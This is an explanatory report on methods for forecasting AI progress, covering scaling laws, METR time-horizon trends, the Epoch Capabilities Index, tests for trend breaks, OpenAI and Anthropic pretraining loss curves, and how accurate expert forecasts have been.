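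### Which questions a scaling law can answer

A scaling law is the best available method for a narrow set of metric questions. A developer can use one to estimate the final loss of a planned model, to choose between a larger model and more data, or to estimate how much computing power a given loss will require. To predict when a model will reach that loss, a forecaster also has to predict how fast computing power will grow, and any error in that prediction carries over to the date.

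Test scores are harder to predict. A scaling law for scores is worth trying if smaller models already succeed some of the time, the training data and post-training will stay much the same, and the task has scaled regularly in the past. Outsiders can rarely check these conditions for a company's next model. They also can't compare losses between companies, because each company measures loss on its own code.

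A scaling law cannot predict the effects of new training methods. Its constants describe how models improve under the methods that produced the data, and a new method can change those constants or bring gains that loss does not measure. The switch from the 2020 recipe to Chinchilla's changed the constants. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the switch was equivalent to multiplying computing power by 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by 4 for models the size of Google's much larger PaLM. Reinforcement learning brought gains that loss does not measure. In both cases the old curve still described the old method fairly well but gave no indication of the new one.

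Once a method exists, developers can quickly measure how it scales. OpenAI reported that large-scale reinforcement learning, like pretraining, tends to improve with more computing power, so a developer can run small experiments and fit a new curve to help forecast o3's successors. In early 2024, before OpenAI had released a reasoning model, outsiders had no such curve to extend.

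## How accurate have extrapolations of AI test results been?

Outsiders without a scaling curve for a company's models can still test the finished models. Test results reflect everything that went into a model, including reinforcement learning, so a trend in them can continue even when the training method changes. METR's time horizons are the best-known series of such results.

### How METR measures a time horizon

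For most of 2026, METR's test suite had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure how hard a task is, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timings and uses an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

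For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the model succeeds at 86% of 16-minute tasks, 50% of 128-minute tasks and 14% of 17-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is therefore 128 minutes, and the same equation gives an 80% horizon of 26 minutes.

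On tasks about two hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a horizon of about two hours doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours.

To get the doubling time, METR takes the models that set a record when they came out, plots the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. If the line rises by 1.86 doublings a year, the doubling time is 196 days. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

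### From seven months to 3.6

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put it at 3.6 months, after METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3-fold a year, while doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold.

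Part of that difference comes from the choice of models and tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its suite of 170 tasks with the one of 228 and published doubling times for both:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With the old tasks, leaving out everything before 2024 almost halves the doubling time. The new tasks shorten it further because they make the line steeper. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The first row hardly moves because METR did not retest the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The fastest January figure, 89 days, is shorter than November's 3.6 months, so the doubling time did not shrink with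 every new estimate.

The original trend underestimated the following year's progress. In early 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to 3.3 hours a year later. In February 2026 METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.6 and fell outside the interval. The original trend would not have reached 12 hours until about 13 months after that measurement. Doubling every four months, which METR had already suggested as the pace of 2024, would have given 8 hours, inside the interval. Both forecasts were much more accurate than assuming the horizon would stay at an hour.

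### Scoring a forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR published a forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of that year. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile about 15 and the 80th percentile about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised that to 24 because recent growth might have been faster (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

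Forecasts based on METR's old-suite data depended most on the year chosen as the start of the trend. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours in late November 2025, the trend since 2019 gives 20 hours at the end of 2026, the trend since 2023 gives 26, and the trend since 2024 gives 62. Cotra's median was close to the middle figure.

Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its 12-hour horizon was already close to the bottom of Cotra's range for December. The forecast is for the end of December 2026, but extending the February result to that date gives a rough score. The table shows the horizon this would produce.

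| Opus 4.6's true horizon in February | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (lower bound) | 15 hours | 42 hours |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 35 hours | 96 hours |
| 66 hours (upper bound) | 192 hours | 528 hours |

Only the lowest starting point combined with the slower growth gives a figure below Cotra's median. If the true figure is 35 hours, the forecast was a little low but reasonable. If it is 96 hours, the median was too low by a factor of four. Assuming Cotra's percentiles describe a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the forecast implied only about a 1% chance of a result that high.

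The second case looks more likely, since METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months. Cotra evidently thought so too, and by March expected more than 100 hours. The forecast was right about the direction and the exponential form, but its range was too narrow given that the growth rate was uncertain. It is less clear whether anyone could have known in January that the faster rate would last.

### How much can the horizons be trusted?

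The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human completion times would affect the results. METR treats each time as exact, although it may come from only a handful of people and excludes failed attempts. Counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

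If every horizon is off by the same factor of 2.3, the predicted date of reaching any threshold shifts by only about eight months when horizons double every seven months, and by about four months when they double every 3.6 months. An error that grows with task length is a bigger problem. For example, METR may have used stronger professionals for its harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

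Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI models. The curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely increased. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than a straight line did.

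This mostly changes the horizons of models from the GPT-4 era and hardly affects those of the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they calculated each model's ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be more reliable as a measure of ability than of task length. This matters for forecasts because the suite they studied has no tasks longer than about 30 hours. Another flat stretch beyond that length would make horizons rise sharply, while a steep one would slow their growth.

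The 80% horizons are less reliable than the 50% ones. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. As METR (2026) acknowledges, a model can therefore get better at hard tasks and end up with a lower 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. Moss also fitted four plausible trend curves to METR's data, and they matched it about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

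Forecasters have few other measurements to check METR's against. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. METR supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements. METR's measurements share tasks, procedures and curve-fitting choices, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend. Only seven systems had both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute, far too few to forecast horizons from training compute. None of the 35 open-weight systems in the sample had a METR horizon.

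Costa also compared METR's two suites using the seven systems tested on both. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At the central value, a tenfold improvement on the old suite corresponds to a 16-fold improvement on the new one. A forecaster who combines old and new results without adjusting for this will see a speed-up that comes partly from the change of suite. Estimating the relationship to within about 10% would take around 31 systems tested on both.

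### Why scores need a log-odds scale

Most AI tests report the percentage of correct answers, which cannot grow exponentially for long, and a straight line also forecasts it poorly. The table compares two straight-line forecasts with the scores that would result if the log-odds of a correct answer rose by exactly 1 each year.

| Year | Actual score | Line through years 0 and 1 | Line through years 2 and 3 |
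|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | |
| 2 | 27% | 19% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 26% | 50% |
| 4 | 73% | 33% | 73% |
| 5 | 88% | 41% | 96% |
| 6 | 95% | 48% | 119% |

The early forecaster predicts half the true score for year 6, and the later one predicts an impossible score. Someone who converted the first two scores to log-odds (−3 and −2), added 1 for each further year and converted back would get every row right. This works because the example assumes steady growth in log-odds, but the scale also makes sense in general. A 10-point gain from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the errors, while the same gain from 89% to 99% removes ten-elevenths of them and is about six times as large in log-odds.

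Costa's audit gives a real example from six systems scored on both MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, a gain on one test went with a gain of about the same size on the other (a slope of 0.98). In raw percentages, the slope was 1.31. The sample is very small, and the two tests differ in content as well as difficulty.

The scale also needs the right floor and ceiling. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25%, so a score of 30% is only slightly better than guessing. Its plain log-odds are −0.85. Using (score − 25) ÷ (100 − score) as the odds gives −2.64, which is a much better starting point for a trend. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a forecaster who expects 100% will mistake the test's ceiling for a plateau in AI.

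### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test is useful for forecasting only while models get some of it right and some of it wrong. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines many tests to cover a longer period. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the formula behind it:

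log-odds of model m's score on benchmark b = α_b × (C_m − D_b)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. (The public index uses a different scale, with GPT-5 around 150 instead of 2.65.)

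The best models' capability had been rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. For GPT-5, the formula predicts a score of 93% on WinoGrande, and another year of progress at that rate would raise it to 96%. On a hypothetical harder test with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 4, the same progress would raise the score from 20% to 69%, and a second year would raise it to 95%. Capability rises at the same steady rate in both cases, but the scores on the harder test would look like a breakthrough.

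Ho and colleagues extended the line to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4. They found that capability predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), and used this relationship to convert the forecast into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. By the same conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies horizons by 7.6 each year. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours, horizons would reach about 45 hours at the end of 2026, nearly twice Cotra's median. The index was therefore probably a better guide to 2026 than METR's own long-run trend, though the conversion relies on METR's data.

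The 2028 forecast cannot be scored yet, but one company's progress has already outpaced its earlier trend. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR found that capability on Anthropic's internal version of the index rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. A straight line from the earlier year would have predicted only about half of that gain.

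One number also hides differences between models. For example, Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images. The index predicts scores less accurately on benchmarks with few results. Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, since a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, so claims that progress is exponential or stalling describe the measure as much as the AI. This is a good reason to forecast results on a named test and to be wary of forecasts of "capability" in general.

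### When models outgrow the test

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it and their scores no longer measure how good they are. METR's January revision increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This reduced the uncertainty for Opus 4.5, whose upper bound fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Three weeks later METR added Opus 4.6, whose upper bound was 5.5 times its central estimate.

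The reason is that Opus 4.6 failed too few of the tasks. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. With so little data on long tasks, the results also depend more on the method of analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. In May, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's median forecast was already above that limit when it was published.

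Longer tasks are expensive to build and time, and they may not measure the same thing as shorter ones. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Cotra suspects that teams could similarly split many real projects lasting months into pieces of a few weeks. If so, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and a forecast of when it will reach 1,000 hours would mean little. Cotra doubts that projects can be fully split up this way, because dividing a six-month project well might take two months.

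### Work that is hard to check

METR's original tasks have clear instructions, and a program can score the results. Reinforcement learning works best on this kind of task. Epoch AI found that AI progress had recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check, and warned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

METR's November update tested models on tasks that require judgment without fast feedback. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded, and in another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful and that models judged the arguments less well than people did. Models are improving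 at this work too. METR rated the newest ones "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two grades a year apart are not enough to fit a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from ECI scores with internal figures for real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

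A 33-fold gap could be just a delay of five doublings, or 18 months if AI improves as fast at real work as at METR's tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends, at different levels, in areas such as self-driving and computer use. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, so the gap was widening. This evidence is weak because it covers only four months and relies on an uncertain 80% measure, though it is consistent with the results from METR's judgment tasks.

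For some work, the time a task takes people may be the wrong measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR test on video understanding and a 2026 study of a broad range of economic tasks, both of which found that the time people needed was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed. Even an accurate doubling time for software tasks can't predict when AI will be able to do such work.

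## How can a real change of trend be told from noise?

Anyone who extends a trend has to choose how much of the record to use. For METR's time horizons, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 raised the forecast for the end of 2026 from 20 hours to 62 hours. The shorter record is the better guide if progress really changed pace in 2024, but not if a few unusually good results only made it look that way.

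### Fitting two lines instead of one

The usual test compares one straight line with two lines that meet at a breakpoint:

value = a + b × t + c × (time since the breakpoint, or 0 before it)

Here b is the original slope and c is the change in slope. A program tries many breakpoints and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because the program can set c to zero. With few measurements, they can also fit much better by luck. For example, a breakpoint just before the last measurement lets the second line pass exactly through that measurement, whatever its value. Searching for the best date makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the date is chosen in advance, and ten independent tries would raise it to 40%. The true rate is between the two, because neighbouring breakpoints use nearly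 the same data.

Researchers therefore penalise the extra parameters, often with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n × ln(average squared error) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of measurements and k the number of parameters, and the fit with the lower BIC wins. The second line adds two parameters, the new slope and the date of the break. With 13 measurements, the two-line fit has to cut the average squared error by about a third to win. If both extra parameters behaved like ordinary ones, noise around a single straight line would give two lines the lower BIC about 17% of the time with 13 measurements and about 4% with 40. Series of leading AI models usually have much closer to 13 measurements than 40.

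*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, applied this test to METR's record-setting models and found that two lines did better than one. It then refitted the lines a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. Half of the breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, but the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024. It is therefore more certain that the trend changed than when it changed. The date matters for finding the cause, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, after most of these breakpoints.

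A kink in a trend can also come from the scale used to measure it. The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes could have contributed to the apparent speed-up in 2024. It cannot explain the growth that followed, because the leading models had passed that range by early 2025.

### How long a faster pace takes to show

Suppose the doubling time of horizons shortens from seven months to four. Horizons then grow by 0.25 doublings a month instead of 0.143, so after six months they are only 0.64 doublings, or a factor of 1.6, above the old trend.

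A change of trend is harder to notice when individual models scatter widely around the trend. The table is based on the assumptions that a new record model appears every two months and that a change is noticeable once the expected gap is at least twice the random error.

| Typical scatter of one model | Months to stand out, newest model only | Months to stand out, all models since the change |
|---|---|---|
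| 0.25 doublings (a factor of 1.2) | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 doublings (a factor of 1.4) | 10 | 8 |
| 1 doubling (a factor of 2) | 20 | 12 |

The last column uses a slope fitted to all the new models, which averages out some of the noise. If the scatter is 0.5 doublings and four models are released 2, 4, 6 and 8 months after the change, the change in slope is 2.3 times its random error (0.107 × √(4 + 16 + 36 + 64) ÷ 0.5 = 2.3).

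These figures are optimistic because they assume that the forecaster knows the old rate and the date of the change. If the old doubling time might have been six months, the gap widens by only 0.083 doublings a month and takes 12 months to reach one doubling, instead of just over nine. METR's intervals also suggest errors of about 0.6 doublings for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.3 for Opus 4.6, although models tested on the same tasks share some of that error. A forecaster should therefore expect to wait most of a year, and perhaps longer, before a change of this size is clear.

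### The speed-up of 2024

By March 2025, the faster pace had lasted about a year. In that time, a shift to four-month doublings would have put progress 1.3 doublings ahead of the earlier trend, enough to raise suspicion of a real change. METR mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months, but according to *METR Time Horizons* that estimate used only six models.

Even if the trend had definitely changed, that would not have shown whether the new pace would last. In 2025 a LessWrong discussion, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, proposed that companies were quickly scaling up reinforcement learning until it used about as much computing power as pretraining. Once reinforcement learning had caught up, growth could return to its old rate, leaving the trend less than a year ahead of where it would have been. For example, a year of four-month doublings would produce three doublings,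 which would take 21 months at the old rate, so the lasting gain would be nine months.

The catch-up produces the same data as a permanent change until it ends, so no breakpoint test can separate them before then. Afterwards the two forecasts diverge by 0.107 doublings a month, and the waiting times in the table start again from that point. Forecasters in early 2025 could therefore not have expected a clear answer before about the start of 2026. METR's measurement of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 favoured the permanent change.

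Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports a break in April 2024, after which the best score on its index, the ECI, rose 90% faster. In METR's time horizons, it found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The LessWrong refits of METR's data put the typical break in April 2024, which is another reason to distrust exact dates.

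Individual ECI scores are uncertain, but the gain after the break was far larger than the errors. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, with an interval from 115 to 133, and GPT-4o scored 128 in May 2024. These two scores alone are weak evidence about the old slope. But GPT-5.2 scored 152 in December 2025, with an interval from 149 to 157.

In April 2026 Epoch AI used a stricter test. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date, to the early part of each series and scored them mainly on how well they predicted the next six months. It then added another observation and repeated the process. A curve that fits noise usually predicts new data badly, so this test guards against false alarms better than comparing how well curves fit old data. On three of the four metrics, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for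 other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test supported a speed-up but didn't establish its rate.

The fourth metric, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. However, the metric had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break might not have shown up. The three positive results also need some caution, because the researchers already knew about reasoning models when they chose to include a curve that treats them separately.

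### Whose trend changed?

An industry-wide trend can break because a different company takes the lead. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic split the ECI record by company. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the top scores. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. Each company had therefore sped up once, at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

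METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI helping with research, but nostalgebraist suggests that it may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier. The timing fits both explanations, so we can't tell from the break alone which is right.

The size of the change is also uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the rate doubled, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay refitted METR's chart with a one-off jump when the large Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and this also matched the data well. A jump in the middle of a short series makes a single line through the later points steeper, so a fit that allows no jump will count some of the jump as a faster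 rate.

This dispute affects whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra explains that the threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it, but progress at 1.63 times the old rate would fall short.

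### OpenAI's loss record

The sharpest break in any published AI series is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two lines to the results for 13 models and found a breakpoint in February 2026. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4's loss was about 0.91. A fall from there to 0.76, the level of OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs, would take almost seven years at the old rate and just under one year at the new rate.

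The ratio of seven depends heavily on the first line, which averages two very different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 in the year (by Epoch AI's dates) from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then by only about 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. The 2026 rate is only about twice as fast as the rate in the first period, but roughly 30 times as fast as the rate in the second. METR's own alternative fits gave ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll.

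Random scatter is still an unlikely explanation for the break. GPT-4.5 was furthest from the flat stretch, at about 0.03 below its neighbours. If we take 0.03 as the typical scatter, the 2026 models should have stood out from the old trend after five or six months. By November the expected gap was 0.10, more than three times the scatter.

A measurement fault is harder to rule out. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.90 to 0.95. Real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could be missing from the chart. This would make the flat stretch misleading, but it would not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz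 doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

### Three explanations for the fall

One possible cause is AI-assisted research. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports that OpenAI's AI systems have begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's best public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times. Much data work consists of trying a different selection of text and measuring the result, which may suit automated researchers because they could run many such tests. But Patel and Han's experiments were tiny by industry standards, and they expect careful data selection to matter less for large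 models.

The timing fits this explanation poorly. Models released in early 2026 depended on research from 2025, when AI was a weaker research assistant, and help that improves gradually should change the trend gradually. AI assistance is more plausible as a reason for the loss to keep falling later in the year than as the reason it began to fall.

Larger training runs could also lower the loss. GPT-4.5, which was much bigger than the models released around the same time, reached 0.876 in February 2025, about the same level as GPT-5.5 in 2026, so part of the pattern may reflect when OpenAI chose to release large models. Steady growth in computing power would not be enough to explain the pattern, though, because under a scaling law it should make the yearly falls in loss shrink over time. Either OpenAI's training runs grew much faster than before, or its methods improved. Anthropic's experience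 shows that very large training runs are not essential. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

The remaining explanation is that delayed work arrived all at once. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations must beat, and points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it had not been able to use before. GPT-6.2 followed roughly five or six months after Spud, and outside estimates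 put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again.

That seems right for the start of the break, because it explains the flat stretch and its sudden end. AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity subtracts the time spent waiting, so two years of progress that arrive after a two-year stall would score zero. Even at the slow rate of 0.022 a year, the fall of about 0.12 from February to November equalled 5.3 years of progress, or 4.6 after subtracting the nine months that passed. Several models shared that gain, so no single model came close to the ten-year threshold.

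### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, from the first Claude to its most capable internal system. The data differ from OpenAI's, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. METR added a comparison to its original analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat (Techkoll reports both points).

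Anthropic had no long stall and its break was weaker, which supports the idea of a backlog at OpenAI. But OpenAI's backlog cannot explain why Anthropic sped up at all. Something that affected both companies, such as AI assistance or faster growth in computing power, probably contributed. Its effect on loss is probably closer to Anthropic's mild bend than to OpenAI's factor of seven.

### Why the capability indices show no matching break

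Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, has a break in early 2026, though one might be expected if pretraining suddenly improved much faster. In a note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested a reason. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. Models can write at length in the tests behind both indices, so this skill can raise scores while the loss stays flat. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from this skill until 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, total progress could have stayed steady. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports.

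The idea fits the results for o1 and o3 and Ivanov's estimate for downloadable models, but the numbers are hard to reconcile completely. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 8.8 points higher on the ECI. At that ratio, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would raise scores by about 49 points a year. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models gained only about 15 points a year from all causes, so scores should have risen much faster in 2026 than before, even if gains from longer answers had stopped entirely. The ratio comes from only one pair of models, so the same fall in loss may now raise scores far less. Alternatively, the sample of OpenAI's code may exaggerate how much pretraining improved in general.

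The indices could also have missed a small break. The interval for GPT-5.2's ECI score is 8 points wide, which implies a typical error of about 2 points. If progress had doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, scores would have risen above the old trend by twice that error in just over three months. If progress had sped up by one fifth, this would have taken 16 months. The steady ECI is therefore good evidence against a dramatic acceleration in tested ability in early 2026, but very weak evidence against a modest one.

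### Which data would decide

The most useful missing figure is the computing power used to train each model. On the chart of loss against compute that Raschka would like to see, the three explanations would look different:

| Explanation | Loss plotted against training compute | Loss over the next year or two |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Old and new models lie on one curve | Falls only as fast as computing power allows |
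| Delayed work arriving together | Models drop once to a lower curve in early 2026 | Slows when the backlog runs out |
| AI-assisted research | Models keep dropping to lower curves | Keeps falling quickly, perhaps faster |

OpenAI could separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger runs by training small models with its 2024, 2025 and 2026 methods on the same amount of computing power. Measuring loss per character on several kinds of text would remove the tokenizer problem and show whether the improvement extends beyond OpenAI's code. The dates when pretraining finished would also help, since a model can be released months later. To credit AI assistance, researchers would also need records of which improvements AI found and evidence of whether people would have found them soon anyway.

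Without any of this, outsiders have to wait for new models. If OpenAI's loss returned to its old rate, the gap to the 2026 trend would grow by 0.011 a month, and the slowdown would take five or six months to stand out. Deliberate delays could make even that test hard to interpret. In late November, according to Faisal, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks, and companies may adopt the common limits that Pachocki proposed. If they do, a flatter curve could mean either that the backlog has run out or that the companies are keeping to the limits.

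## When do experts and skilled forecasters beat a trend line?

People who follow AI closely can know things that a trend line leaves out, such as a training method a company is still testing. They should therefore do better than extrapolation when a trend is about to change or there is no trend to extend. They have made enough forecasts about AI since 2022 to check this.

### The 2022 tournament

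The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI and climate change, answered 172 questions, with incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on those questions.

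AI did much better than either group expected. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
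| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters. All four results came from the same few years of fast progress in language models, and if they are treated as a single test, they favour the experts' probabilities by only about 3 to 1. If the results were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

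Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

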